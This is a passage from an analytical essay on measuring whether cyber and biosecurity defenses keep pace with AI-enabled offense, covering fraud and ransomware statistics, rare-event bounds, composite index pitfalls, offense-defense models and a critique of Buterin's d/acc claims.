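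Insurance claims are useful data because insurers check losses before paying and know how many customers they have. But those customers aren't typical, since an insurer can turn away companies with poor security. Policy terms also change. Suppose 50 of an insurer's 1,000 customers suffer an attack, and 30 of them lose less than \$50,000. If the insurer raises its deductible from zero to \$50,000, claims fall from 50 to 20 with no change in attacks. Claims per policy are therefore useful for tracking attacks over time only if the policies have the same terms.

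### Removing changes unrelated to AI

Losses were rising quickly before criminals had ChatGPT. The total reported to IC3 grew from \$4.2 billion in 2020 to \$10.3 billion in 2022, or 57% a year, and then to \$20.9 billion in 2025, or 27% a year. Growth has slowed since chatbots became widely available, so the rise since 2023 is weak evidence that AI has helped criminals. But the slowdown isn't evidence that AI has helped defenders, because the earlier years included the pandemic, when people moved much of their lives online.

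The easiest adjustment is for inflation. Losses reported to IC3 rose 67% from 2023 to 2025, but if prices rose 3% a year, they rose 57% in constant dollars.

Changes in reporting habits are harder to correct for. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost \$21 Billion in 2025* gives 859,532 complaints for 2024, so the number rose 17% in 2025, while the average loss per complaint rose 7%. If the number of victims stayed the same and the extra complaints came from people who previously wouldn't have reported, actual losses rose only 7%, or about 4% after inflation. That is an extreme assumption, but IC3's data can't rule it out. A survey of randomly chosen people could, because it would reach victims who never complain.

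The way people record complaints can also change. Phishing complaints from people aged 60 and over rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025, while those from all ages fell by 36%. A shift that large in two years looks more like a change in how complainants or analysts fill in the form than a change in whom criminals target.

Cyentia's figures show what happens after an adjustment for exposure. Since 2008, the number of incidents that companies report each quarter has grown 6.5-fold, but a typical company's chance of having one has grown 3.7-fold. The median loss has grown 15.2-fold, or nearly eightfold relative to the company's revenue. The adjustments remove about half of each increase and still leave a large one. The trend is long, though, at roughly 8% a year for the chance of an incident, and most of it came before 2023. It is also uneven. The largest companies have become a third less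 likely to have an incident and small businesses twice as likely, which fits Murphy and Stone's concern about organizations that can't keep up. (For all these figures to be right, companies in between must have fared considerably worse, unless Cyentia calculated them differently.)

Fraud losses can be roughly adjusted using cryptocurrency data. IC3 publishes three years of crypto-linked losses for complainants aged 60 and over. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*, an earlier Chainalysis study, put yearly growth in stablecoin activity at around 77%, presumably for 2024. Stablecoins are digital tokens designed to hold a fixed value, such as one dollar.

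| Complainants aged 60 and over | 2023 | 2024 | Growth | Growth relative to stablecoin activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto-linked losses | \$1.65 billion | \$2.84 billion | 72% | -3% |
| Crypto-linked complaints | 16,968 | 33,369 | 97% | 11% |

After this adjustment, the rise in losses disappears and a small part of the rise in complaints remains. But stablecoin activity is a poor match for the victims because it includes companies and traders worldwide. If the number of older Americans who own cryptocurrency grew by only 20%, losses per owner rose 43%. Losses rose another 53% in 2025, so the adjusted trend stayed flat only if stablecoin activity grew just as much. The adjustment shows only that growth in use could explain most of the increase in 2024.

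Normalizing loss figures can't remove the effects of police action or attackers' choice of targets. TechTarget reports that law enforcement was critical to the fall in ransom payments in 2024. But other gangs can replace the ones police disrupt. According to Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025*, sustained police pressure pushed LockBit from first place to 35th among the most active ransomware groups, and Qilin took first place.

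A single target can also dominate a year's losses. Garcia (2025) reports in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* that North Korea took about 59% of the more than \$3.4 billion in cryptocurrency stolen in 2025. The FBI put one theft, from the exchange Bybit, at \$1.5 billion. Analysts should therefore publish such totals with and without the largest case.

### When ransom payments fall and victims rise

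The reported 8% fall in ransom payments in 2025, from \$892 million to \$820 million, is probably an artifact of comparing a revised total with a first estimate. Chainalysis raises its totals as it finds more payments from past years. Its first estimate for 2024 was \$813 million, so payments rose 1% if first estimates are compared. The company expects its 2025 total to approach or exceed \$900 million. It also raised its 2022 figure by 24%, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached \$1.1B in 2023*. The fall in 2024 is better supported. Chainalysis first put it at 35%, and it is still about 29% with the revised 2024 total.

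Ransomware payments stayed flat in 2025 while claimed victims rose by half. Gangs post victims' names on leak sites to press them to pay. SANS's *Are Ransomware Victims Paying Less?* points out that more posts could mean fewer victims are paying and gangs are carrying out more of their threats. Suppose gangs attack 100 companies in each of two years and post only those that refuse to pay. If the share that pays falls from 60% to 40%, posts rise from 40 to 60, a 50% increase with no change in the number of attacks. The security firm Arete also told Chainalysis that some groups reposted old victims or copied names from other gangs' sites.

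More victims seem to be refusing to pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's payment rates as 78.9% in 2022, 72.2% in 2023, 63.8% in 2024 and 28.8% in 2025. The 2025 figure will probably rise as Chainalysis finds more payments, but a 10% increase, like the revision to the 2024 total, would bring it only to about 32%. Experts interviewed for The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* say companies have learned that criminals often don't delete stolen data as promised, and that victims who pay are more likely to be attacked again.

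The median payment also rose, from \$12,738 to \$59,556, but the explanations conflict. The Record says gangs are focusing on larger victims. Corsin Camichel, whose company eCrime.ch counts the leak-site claims, sees a shift toward small and medium-sized businesses. Poddar (2026), in *Ransomware attacks soar as hackers pivot to small businesses*, agrees with Camichel and adds that large organizations have refused to pay, which by itself would lower the median. The payment rates and the growth in claims together imply about a third fewer payments and a mean payment roughly 36% higher. The median rose far more than that, which suggests many of the smallest payments disappeared. Gangs could therefore be attacking more small businesses and getting paid by fewer of them. Payment rates by victim size would show whether this is happening.

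A lower payment rate helps defenders because it makes attacks less profitable. But ransom payments measure criminals' income rather than victims' losses. Chainalysis cites an estimate that the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover caused £1.9 billion (about \$2.5 billion) in damage, three times the total ransom payments Chainalysis traced that year. ASIS International reports that the casino company MGM refused to pay in 2023 and estimated its damage at over \$100 million. When a victim refuses to pay, total payments fall even if refusing costs the victim more than the ransom.

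### Fraud labeled as AI-enabled

The FBI's 2025 report was the first to give AI its own section. It counts 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of \$893 million, or 2.2% of all complaints and 4.3% of all losses. The FBI labels a complaint AI-related if it mentions AI, so the count could include an investor who lost money to a fake "AI trading fund" even if the criminals never used AI. It would miss a victim who spent months talking to a chatbot they took for a person, because their complaint would not mention AI.

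SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) calls the \$893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", but a total that includes false cases isn't strictly a floor. Still, the cases that victims don't recognize probably outnumber the false ones, and the FBI says that many victims don't realize how far AI may be involved. Investment scams make up 71% of the AI-related losses. Cases labeled AI-related account for 7% of all investment fraud losses but only 1% of losses from business email compromise, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money. Criminals may use AI more in investment scams, or they may just mention it more. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime covers only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints, so outsiders can't tell what kind of crime the other 40% describe.

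Next year's figure will be hard to compare with this one, because public awareness of AI is growing. Suppose that criminals use AI in 300 of 1,000 frauds. Victims notice and report it in 10% of those cases, and 2% of victims in the other 700 cases mention AI anyway, so 44 complaints mention AI. If victims start to notice and report it in 20% of the AI cases, the number rises to 74, a 68% increase with no change in criminals' behavior. Investigators could avoid this problem by examining the messages and recordings from a random sample of fraud cases each year, whether or not the victim mentioned AI.

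Much larger figures are estimates rather than records. beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated \$148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports a Consumer Federation of America estimate that online crime truly cost \$148.2 billion in 2025, and AI-enabled fraud \$6.3 billion. These estimates and the federation's estimate for cryptocurrency are each about 7.1 times the FBI's figure, so the \$6.3 billion appears to contain no new information about AI. It would be accurate only if people underreported AI-related fraud exactly as much as other crime. beSpacific is also wrong to call it "another" \$6.3 billion, because the FBI's AI label overlaps with its types of crime, and adding the two would count the same losses twice.

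Forecasts by consultancies and security vendors, some of which also sell fraud detection, depend on an assumed growth rate. A small change in that rate makes a large difference. After five years, a loss of \$1 billion becomes \$3.7 billion at 30% a year and \$5.4 billion at 40%. Analysts should keep these forecasts out of a series of recorded losses, though they can check them later against losses recorded under the same definition.

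### Catastrophes that have not happened

No one has caused a pandemic with the help of AI since 2023. This sounds reassuring, but three years are too short to show much. If such events happen at a constant average rate of $\lambda$ a year, independently of one another, the chance of none in $T$ years is $e^{-\lambda T}$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{T} \approx \frac{3}{T}$$

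With $T = 3$, the bound is about one event a year. Nobody expects AI-enabled pandemics that often, so three years without one rules out only rates that were already implausible. Lowering the bound to one per century would take 300 years without an event.

Three years without an event also barely help to distinguish between plausible rates. The chance of seeing no events in that time is 97% if the rate is one per century and 86% if it is one every 20 years. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.13, so the absence of an event should hardly change anyone's view of which rate is right, even though one is five times the other. The formula also assumes that the risk is constant. If the risk doubled each year as models improved, the bound for the third year would be about 1.7 events a year.

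Large cyberattacks are more common, but the same caution applies to the fall in insurers' catastrophe payouts. If a catastrophe happens once every five years on average, there is a 37% chance of five quiet years in a row even if security doesn't improve. Counts of disasters can also include the same one many times. Healey and Jain find that countries and US states declared no emergencies because of cyberattacks before 2015 and a growing number since, but most of those declarations were about a single attack, on the fuel company Colonial Pipeline.

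### Near misses and exercises

Failed attacks are more frequent than disasters, so they can reveal a trend sooner. In 2025, IC3's recovery team tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth \$1.16 billion, and banks froze \$679 million, or 58%. The share frozen is a good indicator for this kind of fraud because it includes both the attacks defenders stopped and those they didn't. It probably overstates the share frozen across all fraud, since the team can act only when victims report the fraud soon enough.

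In one case, the team had a bank account frozen in March after a fraud against a home buyer in Missouri. In April, a city government in Oregon sent more than \$6 million to the same account. Because of the freeze, the bank holding the account questioned the transfer, and the city's bank recalled the money.

The FBI also warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025 and estimates that this saved them \$226 million. This estimate is weaker evidence than frozen money because it depends on a guess about how much more the victims would have lost.

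The number of near misses is ambiguous by itself. If attacks double from 100 to 200 and defenders stop 120 instead of 50, near misses rise by 140%. The share of attacks stopped rises from 50% to 60%, but the number that succeed also rises, from 50 to 80. Analysts should therefore report both the share stopped and the number that succeed.

In biology, a refused DNA order is a near miss only if the buyer meant harm, which is often impossible to establish. Test orders and simulated outbreaks are better substitutes for harm statistics, but they measure only how well a defense works when someone attacks, not how often anyone will attack, so they can't give the probability of a catastrophe.

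### How long a change takes to reach the totals

Loss statistics lag behind AI capabilities because criminals need time to get a new model and learn to use it, victims to notice and report their losses, and statisticians to publish. The FBI released its 2025 figures in April 2026. FinCEN published its 2024 ransomware data on December 4, 2025, using reports filed up to February 2025, so late reports for 2024 are missing. The newest annual loss figures therefore cover a period before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra and can't show whether those models have helped criminals.

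Annual totals add a further delay. Suppose a model comes out on September 1 and raises criminals' monthly takings by 30% from December onward. That year's losses rise by only 2.5%, which nobody would notice when the figures come out the next April. Figures for the first full year of higher losses come out a year later, 19 months after the model's release. By then, the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks would have grown about 16-fold, at the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI estimated in February 2026.

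Monthly figures would shorten the wait, and data from some criminal markets may give earlier warning. Chainalysis tracks payments to initial access brokers, who sell access to companies' networks, and finds that spikes in these payments typically come about 30 days before increases in ransom payments and leak-site posts. The analysis covers only 2025, so the pattern needs testing on other years.

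The average price of network access has also fallen, from \$1,427 in early 2023 to \$439 in early 2026, according to Darkweb IQ data cited by Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ, a security firm, names AI-assisted tools as one cause, so AI may have made break-ins cheaper. But it also describes a large supply of cheap access of limited use, while full control of a large company's network still sells at a premium. The average can therefore fall because sellers offer more low-quality access, even if the price of each kind stays the same. A monthly price for one fixed type of access would be a better early indicator.

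## Putting unlike measurements side by side

Suppose AI's hacking ability doubles every four months, and coverage of an important defense rose from 90% to 95% last year. These two measurements don't show that defense is falling behind. The ability grew eightfold in a year, but the size of the defensive gain depends on whether it is measured as a five-point rise in coverage or a halving of the uncovered share.

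| How to express a rise in coverage from 90% to 95% | Change |
|---|---|
| Percentage points | Up 5 |
| Share of systems covered | Up 5.6% |
| Share of systems left unprotected | Down 50% |
| Odds that a given system is covered | From 9:1 to 19:1, or up 111% |

Defensive coverage can't exceed 100%, so from 90% it can grow by at most 11%. If offensive capability grows by more than that, a comparison of percentage growth will show offense winning, however well defenders do. The unprotected share is better for judging the risk to a system that attackers pick at random. When coverage rises from 90% to 95%, the unprotected share halves, and so does that risk. The share is less useful if attackers scan the whole internet for open systems, because they would still find 50,000 in every million.

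The offensive figure is just as sensitive to the unit. Suppose a skilled human could break into 60% of company networks in under two hours and 80% in under 16. A model whose time horizon grows from two hours to 16 then has roughly 80% of networks within reach instead of 60%. The eightfold increase in task length raises the number of networks within reach by only a third, and that smaller figure is easier to compare with coverage.

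### Other mismatches

Analysts often compare the best model with a typical defender. For example, GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's hardest simulated network without its cyber safeguards, while only 32% of British businesses had a policy of applying updates within two weeks. But few criminals can carry out such an attack yet. Conversely, comparing Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes with criminals' ordinary tools makes defenders look too strong. A fairer comparison matches the model that a particular kind of attacker can get with the defenders that attacker would target. Even a single company can need two entries. Murphy and Stone note that some of the large technology companies' security spending also protects their customers, such as people who use Apple devices, but that these customers often run enough software of their own to need further investment.

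Laboratory results and field statistics measure different things. Astra's 100% success rate across completed runs isn't comparable with the share of companies that suffered a break-in last year, because that share also depends on how many attackers tried.

Comparing one side's level with the other's rate of change can support either conclusion about whether defense is keeping up, as the figures for exploited flaws showed. HTTPS has little left to cover in Chrome, and its use there has barely grown since about 2020. Next to a capability that keeps doubling, it looks like a stalled defense. A fair comparison gives both the level and the rate of change for each side.

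Differences in date matter most for fast-moving indicators. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a capability score that is a year newer than the defensive figure beside it exaggerates offense by a factor of 5.9. Coverage of internet routes rose only about six points in a year, so a figure a few months old is still usable. Forecasts also need dates, because the expected advantage can change over time. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* predicts short-term opportunities for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, which can't be combined into one verdict.

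### How a composite index can reverse its verdict

A composite index converts several indicators to a common scale and averages them, and the conversion can decide the result. Suppose an index combines two percentages with time-to-exploit, which is measured in days. The percentages already run from 0 to 100, but the analyst has to choose how many days earn the full 100 points.

| Indicator | Last year | This year | Change in score if 30 days = 100 | Change in score if 90 days = 100 |
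|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systems patched within 30 days | 40% | 52% | +12 | +12 |
| Dangerous test orders refused | 60% | 75% | +15 | +15 |
| Median time-to-exploit | 20 days | 10 days | -33 | -11 |
| Average with equal weights | | | -2 | +5 |

With the same data and weights, defense is losing on one scale and gaining on the other. The choice of scale acts as a hidden weight because each day is worth 3.3 points on one scale and 1.1 on the other. A common alternative is to divide each indicator by its past variation, but the result then depends on which past years the analyst includes.

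The explicit weights also matter. On the 90-day scale, defense appears to be losing if time-to-exploit gets more than about 55% of the weight and the other two indicators share the rest. On the 30-day scale, the threshold is about 29%. Anyone who publishes an index should also publish these thresholds, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the author's judgment. In this example, the author must also decide, without data that could settle it, how many days of warning before an exploit are worth one refused order for dangerous DNA.

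### Time as a common unit

An alternative to an index is to measure both sides in the same unit. Time suits software flaws, because attackers and defenders are racing to reach the same flaw. Suppose that a frontier model can find a flaw in month 0, that maintainers release a fix in month $r$, and that half of the remaining systems install it every $h$ months. The share still unpatched in month $m$ is

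$$U(m)=2^{-(m-r)/h}\qquad\text{for } m\ge r$$

Suppose the fix comes out in month 3 and half of the remaining systems install it each month. When an open-weight model with the same ability arrives, 50% of systems are still unpatched if it is month 4, and 6% if it is month 7. AISI estimates that the open-weight lag is 4 to 7 months, so both results fit its estimate. The fix's release date and the installation rate are assumptions, and the table shows how much the results depend on them.

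| Assumption | Unpatched if the open model arrives in month 4 | Unpatched if it arrives in month 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix in month 3, half install it each month | 50% | 6% |
| Fix in month 2, same installation rate | 25% | 3% |
| Fix in month 3, half install it every half month | 25% | 0.4% |
| Fix in month 3, half install it each month, but 10% of systems never do | 55% | 16% |

If the open model arrives in month 4, releasing the fix a month earlier helps as much as doubling the speed of installation. If it arrives in month 7, faster installation helps more, but the systems that never install the fix matter most because they make up nearly two thirds of those still exposed.

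The calculation assumes that attackers can't use the frontier model and have to wait for another model that can find the flaw from scratch. But a patch reveals where the flaw is. If a weaker model can turn the patch into an exploit, as Google's exploit_agent case suggests, attacks can start in month 3, when every system is still unpatched. Some fixes also take longer than three months, as with many of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by May 2026. For those flaws, no systems are patched when an open model arrives in month 4.

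Measuring in time also assumes that defenders can turn a head start into protection. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives a biological counterexample, in which even a very capable protein predictor may not easily find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker model. A seven-month lead offers little protection if defenders can't produce a treatment in that time.

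### Cost as a common unit

If an attempt costs an attacker $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$, each success costs $c/p$ on average. GPT-6 Astra's median run on AISI's hardest network cost \$429 in computing, and every completed run succeeded, so a success cost roughly the same amount. If a security team had cut the success rate to 30%, a success would have cost about \$1,430. The measure reflects changes on both sides, so if AI halves the cost of an attempt and better defenses halve its chance of success, the cost per success stays the same.

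It is hard to find out what attacks cost. Slayton (2017), in *Author’s Response to Article Review 83*, points out that intruders rarely reveal the failed attempts that preceded their success. Her own laborious study of Stuxnet, one of the best-documented cyberattacks, produced only order-of-magnitude estimates. She estimated that the attackers probably spent hundreds of millions of dollars and Iran tens of millions.

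Cost per success also leaves out the value of the target. Slayton values Iran's nuclear program at around \$10 billion a year, so a two-month delay would have been worth about \$1.7 billion to the attackers, several times what they probably paid.

For defenders, the matching measure is the cost per prevented attack, but nobody can observe how many attacks were prevented. Suppose a company spends \$1 million a year on security and suffers 10 break-ins. It paid \$25,000 per prevented attack if it would otherwise have suffered 50, but \$100,000 if it would have suffered 20. Comparing insured companies that have similar customers but different defenses could narrow the range.

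### Probability as a common unit

The probability that an attack on a defended target succeeds is closest to what most people want to know. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) studies the chance of at least one breach when an attacker has to get past several defenses before anyone notices. A simple formula that behaves in a similar way is

$$P=1-\left(1-e^{-n\lambda\tau}\right)^N$$

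where $n$ is the number of defenses, $\lambda$ is the rate at which defenders detect intruders, $\tau$ is the time an attacker needs to get past each defense, and $N$ is the number of attacks. The paper calls $\lambda\tau$ the defensive speed advantage. With 10 defenses, a speed advantage of 1 and 1,000 attacks, the chance of at least one breach is about 4%. Doubling the number of attacks raises it to 9%. Halving the time that attackers need raises it to 99.9%.

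Defenders could bring the chance back to 4% by doubling either the number of defenses or the speed of detection. In this model, a count of AI-assisted attacks is less useful than a measure of intruders' speed relative to the speed of detection. According to the paper, it is hard to say how AI will change that ratio. Defenders can slow intruders down, for instance by requiring human approval for risky actions or by locking accounts, and attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alerts.

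The formula assumes that attacks are independent and that attackers must beat every defense separately. A stolen administrator password can break the second assumption by getting an intruder past several defenses at once.

Slayton doubts that analysts can estimate such probabilities precisely enough to be useful. In 2015 she asked an organizer of the US National Security Agency's Cyber Defense Exercise how many intrusion attempts a successful breach took. The organizers hadn't counted, because recording attempts would have distracted the participants, and they considered the exercise too artificial to be good evidence. Software can log every attempt in AI tests, which mostly solves the counting problem, but simulated networks are still artificial.

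### Why a single balance is misleading

Each of these units applies only to a stated attacker and target. Offense-defense theory, which political scientists first developed to explain wars between states, gives several reasons not to combine the units into one overall balance.

Robert Jervis's 1978 article "Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma", which Garfinkel and Dafoe call foundational, describes the relative ease of attack and defense in terms of how much each side gets for its investment and how much a side gains by moving first. Defense may be cheap in general while an attacker who has found an unknown flaw still has one chance to do great damage, so a cost ratio can improve without making surprise attacks less dangerous. Jervis also argued that when attacking is easier, states feel more threatened by one another and are more inclined to strike first. The balance between attack and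 defense can therefore affect how often attacks happen as well as how often they succeed.

More defense doesn't always leave states better off. *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, 2024) models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defense has a large advantage. They do worst when offense has a moderate advantage, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other. A large offensive advantage makes war likely, but the wars tend to be smaller and shorter. In this model, a shift toward defense can therefore leave both states worse off if it only reduces a large offensive advantage to a moderate one. The result probably doesn't apply to criminals, because their victims aren't threatening to attack them.

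Even "cyber" is too broad for one row of a table. In the Belfer Center brief, Slayton argues that costs depend on how well each side manages complex technology and how complex its goals are. Getting into a network can be cheap, but sabotaging a particular machine is expensive because the attacker has to understand the physical process, and engineers often pass that knowledge on without writing it down. A table may therefore need separate rows for data theft and sabotage, even for the same attacker and factory. Slayton also finds that attackers and defenders need very similar skills, so a hacking benchmark measures an ability that both sides can use.

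Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the balance can change direction when both sides simply do more of the same thing. In their model of zero-days, a system has $N$ flaws, attackers find $A$ of them at random, and defenders find and patch $D$. The expected number of zero-days that attackers get is

$$E[S]=\min(N,A)\times\frac{N-\min(N,D)}{N}$$

Suppose there are 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders search equally hard. Attackers end up with 9 zero-days if each side finds 10 flaws, 25 if each finds 50, and 9 again if each finds 90. Early growth helps attackers because the two sides mostly find different flaws, while later growth helps defenders because few flaws are left. An indicator that AI has doubled everyone's ability to find flaws therefore can't show who benefits. Doubling from 10 flaws to 20 raises the attackers' total from 9 to 16, while doubling from 45 to 90 cuts it from about 25 to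 9.

The model treats finding a flaw and fixing it as one step. Recent experience with open-source software suggests that this overstates how well defenders do. If both sides find 80 of the 100 flaws but defenders fix only 20, attackers have 64 usable flaws instead of 16. The defensive figure should therefore count fixes.

The model also assumes that each side finds flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they may find many of the same flaws, which helps defenders. The OpenSSH maintainers' reports of repeated rediscovery suggest that this overlap occurs. The model also leaves out new flaws. In practice, defenders gain a lasting advantage only if they find most flaws faster than programmers add them.

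When a defense stops a fixed share of attacks, the number that get through grows in proportion to the number attempted. Suppose defenders fire two interceptors at each incoming missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting, so that 4% of missiles get through. If attackers fire 100 missiles, 4 get through. If both sides fire ten times as many, 40 get through. Similarly, if attackers send ten times as many phishing emails, a filter can still stop 96% of them while the number of victims rises tenfold.

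Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research, so the software pattern may not hold for biosecurity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one study suggesting that offense currently has the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase that advantage.

### The critique of "naive defensive acceleration"

An essay from the blog The Course Correct, reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies this literature to d/acc. It criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that the main way to stay safe from new technologies is to speed up defensive ones until defense dominates. It argues that a defense against one enemy can make another enemy more dangerous, and that peace depends more on political institutions and alliances than on inventions.

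The essay illustrates this with three fictional countries. Like Glaser and Kaufmann, it divides the attacker's cost by the defender's, so a ratio above 1 favors defense. When either country might attack first, it multiplies the ratios for the two directions of attack. Countryland builds walls that raise its combined ratio with Nationplace from 1:2 to 3:1. Its other neighbor, Stateground, has never used its secret biological weapons for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls reduce that danger, and the combined ratio between Countryland and Stateground falls to 1:50. The geometric mean of 3 and 0.02 is about 0.24, so the system overall favors offense.

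The arithmetic mean of the same two ratios is 1.51, which reverses the result and favors defense. Inverting the ratios, so that the defender's cost is on top, gives 0.33 and 50, whose arithmetic mean of about 25 favors offense. The geometric mean favors the same side whichever cost is on top, but it lets a strong defense in one conflict offset a hopeless one in another. Ratios of 100:1 and 1:50 have a geometric mean of about 1.4:1, although the second conflict could still destroy the country. The essay leaves the choice of rule open and suggests alternatives, such as weighting each conflict by the harm it could do.

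The example shows that a defense can backfire, but its numbers are invented, so it doesn't show how often that happens. The essay also accepts that some conflicts have a fixed defender, as when a lone bioterrorist threatens everyone else. Patching PHP or refusing a DNA order is unlikely to frighten a rival country into arming. The argument is more persuasive for missile defense, which Buterin's program also covers and which the essay calls potentially very destabilizing. Buterin's condition that defensive technology shouldn't concentrate power doesn't solve this problem, because a defense can meet that condition and still alarm a neighbor.

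A LessWrong discussion, *a theory of equilibrium in the offense defense balance*, is more optimistic about defenders. When attacks become easier, defenders often respond with more effort or new kinds of defense, so harm rises less than a simple extrapolation would predict. Responding this way takes time, skill and money, which many trailing-edge organizations lack. These responses also make defensive spending an ambiguous indicator, because it may rise when defenders are gaining or when they are reacting to easier attacks. Lohn notes that some writers treat defensive spending that outpaces offensive spending as a sign that offense has the advantage.

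### Rules for a defensible table

A table can present the two sides fairly if it follows five rules.

1. Give each threat its own row, and name the attacker, the goal and the target.
2. Use figures from the same months for both sides. Where that isn't possible, print the date beside each figure.
3. Give ranges, and state whether they reflect chance, disagreement between sources or assumptions.
4. Write "unknown" where nobody has measured something, and name the measurement that would fill the gap.
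5. Don't calculate a total score.

The two rows below apply the rules to figures from Google's counts of exploited vulnerabilities and from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues.

| Threat | Offense | Defense | Measurement needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals break into companies through flaws that already have a patch | Attackers began exploiting about 3 such flaws a month in 2025, and 6 or 7 a month from January to August 2026 | Unknown | Share of exposed systems still unpatched after 30 days, for the same flaws |
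| A novice uses AI to make a virus from ordered DNA | AI multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) in June to August 2025 | Unknown | Share of dangerous test orders that suppliers refused in the same months |

The offensive figures are limited because the first row includes attacks without AI and the second predates the current models. Neither row supports a conclusion yet. Leaving out the unknowns would make it look as if only offense had changed, and a total score would have to assign values to two defenses that nobody has measured. Someone with a limited budget may still need to rank the threats, and can do so openly by stating how much harm they expect from each and how much that estimate would have to change to alter the ranking.

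## What published assessments say has advanced since 2023

Several writers have published conclusions about whether defense is gaining against either of those threats, although nobody has measured it well enough to say. Advocates of d/acc point to technologies that people have built or begun to use. Critics answer that AI is moving faster, or that the people who most need the defenses don't get them. Readers can test each claim by asking whether the evidence shows a technology's invention, its use, or its effect on attacks; what the denominator is; and whether anyone measured offense.

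### Buterin's list of progress

Buterin published *d/acc* in January 2025, a little over a year after his first essay, and opened it with a list of advances that includes prediction markets and zero-knowledge proofs. Prediction markets let people bet on future events, so the prices serve as estimates of probability. Zero-knowledge proofs let someone prove one fact, such as being over 18, without revealing anything else.

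| Claimed advance | What the claim shows | Denominator needed to measure protection |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in verifiable open-source vaccines | Invention | Outbreaks that need a new vaccine |
| Growing recognition of the value of healthy indoor air | A change in opinion | Hours that people spend indoors |
| Community Notes "continuing to shine" | Use, with no number | Views of misleading posts |
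| A breakout year for prediction markets | Use, with no number | Decisions that a forecast could have improved |
| Zero-knowledge proofs in government ID and social media | Use, with no number | Identity checks |

Buterin gives no figures for any of these, and the essay does not measure offense. He was encouraging people to build things, so these omissions are reasonable, but they mean the list can't serve as a baseline. It is also unclear what some of the items defend against. A prediction market, for example, protects people only if someone is trying to mislead them, and a busy market isn't necessarily accurate.

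Buterin's later essays make arguments and propose plans but do not include a second review. *My response to AI 2027* (Buterin, 2025) answers a scenario in which superhuman AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. In February 2026, he proposed combining Ethereum with AI, including private payments for AI services and local models that check transactions, according to 林田's *イーサリアム創設者ブテリン氏、仮想通貨とAIの統合論を公表* ("Ethereum founder Buterin publishes his views on integrating cryptocurrency and AI"). In November, he opposed a plan for safety-minded companies to build the most powerful AI first and then work on making it safe, in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026). EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he would rather spread defensive AI tools so widely that no single organization has a decisive advantage.

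### Checking three of Buterin's claims

The claim about open-source vaccines holds only for early development. Later in the same essay, Buterin writes that the leading vaccine projects are proprietary. The 2026 Ebola outbreak is consistent with that, since the first new Bundibugyo vaccines to reach human trials came from Oxford and Moderna. Buterin's vision for 2042 has instructions for making a vaccine available within weeks of identifying a virus. In 2026, the first person to receive a new vaccine got it in a safety trial, 80 days after the first report to WHO.

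In his reply to *AI 2027*, Buterin suggests that better air could cut the transmission of airborne diseases 4-fold, immediate notice of infection 3-fold, and a stronger immune response in the airways 1.5-fold, which multiplied together make an 18-fold cut. He gives a range of perhaps 10- to 20-fold and says this would stop even measles from spreading. One person with measles is usually estimated to infect 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so an 18-fold cut would be just about enough, but a 10-fold cut would not.

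Those figures also assume that nearly everyone has the defenses. Suppose that each measure works in only half of the encounters where the disease could spread, independently of the others. The share of transmission that remains is

$$\left(0.5+\frac{0.5}{4}\right)\left(0.5+\frac{0.5}{3}\right)\left(0.5+\frac{0.5}{1.5}\right)\approx 0.35$$

That is only a 2.9-fold reduction, so someone who would have infected 15 people still infects about five, and the outbreak keeps growing. Adoption therefore matters more here than the performance of any one device, but nobody knows how many rooms have working purifiers or germicidal lamps.

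Buterin also expects software to become very hard to attack, and supports this with a chart of falling bug rates. The trendline comes from a survey he had an AI research tool compile, and it assumes top-quality security techniques. The evidence is better for memory-safety flaws, as Android's Rust code has had far fewer of them than its C and C++ code. Ordinary software looks worse. In Veracode's latest data, slightly more applications had a common critical flaw than the year before. A historical bug rate can also be low because nobody looked hard enough, as Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox suggest. The claim is plausible for the best new code, but not yet for most of the software people use.

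### Gitcoin's map of "deployed" systems

The crypto funding platform Gitcoin published *d/acc Market Map* in February 2026 to show where defensive acceleration exists "in deployed systems today". The map covers physical and digital projects, and separates those that prevent disaster from those that help people cooperate.

"Deployed" has a very broad meaning here. The examples include the encrypted messenger Signal, an open design standard for computer chips, community solar power, and Balvi and Kanro, two funds through which Buterin gives money to biosecurity and related work. Funding a defense doesn't protect anyone until the grantee's product is in use. Gitcoin says in one place that the two funds together have distributed over \$400 million, and in another attributes the whole amount to Balvi. It names as grantees Varro, which makes sensors for airborne pathogens, and OpenWater, a medical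 imaging company, but doesn't say how many of their devices are in use.

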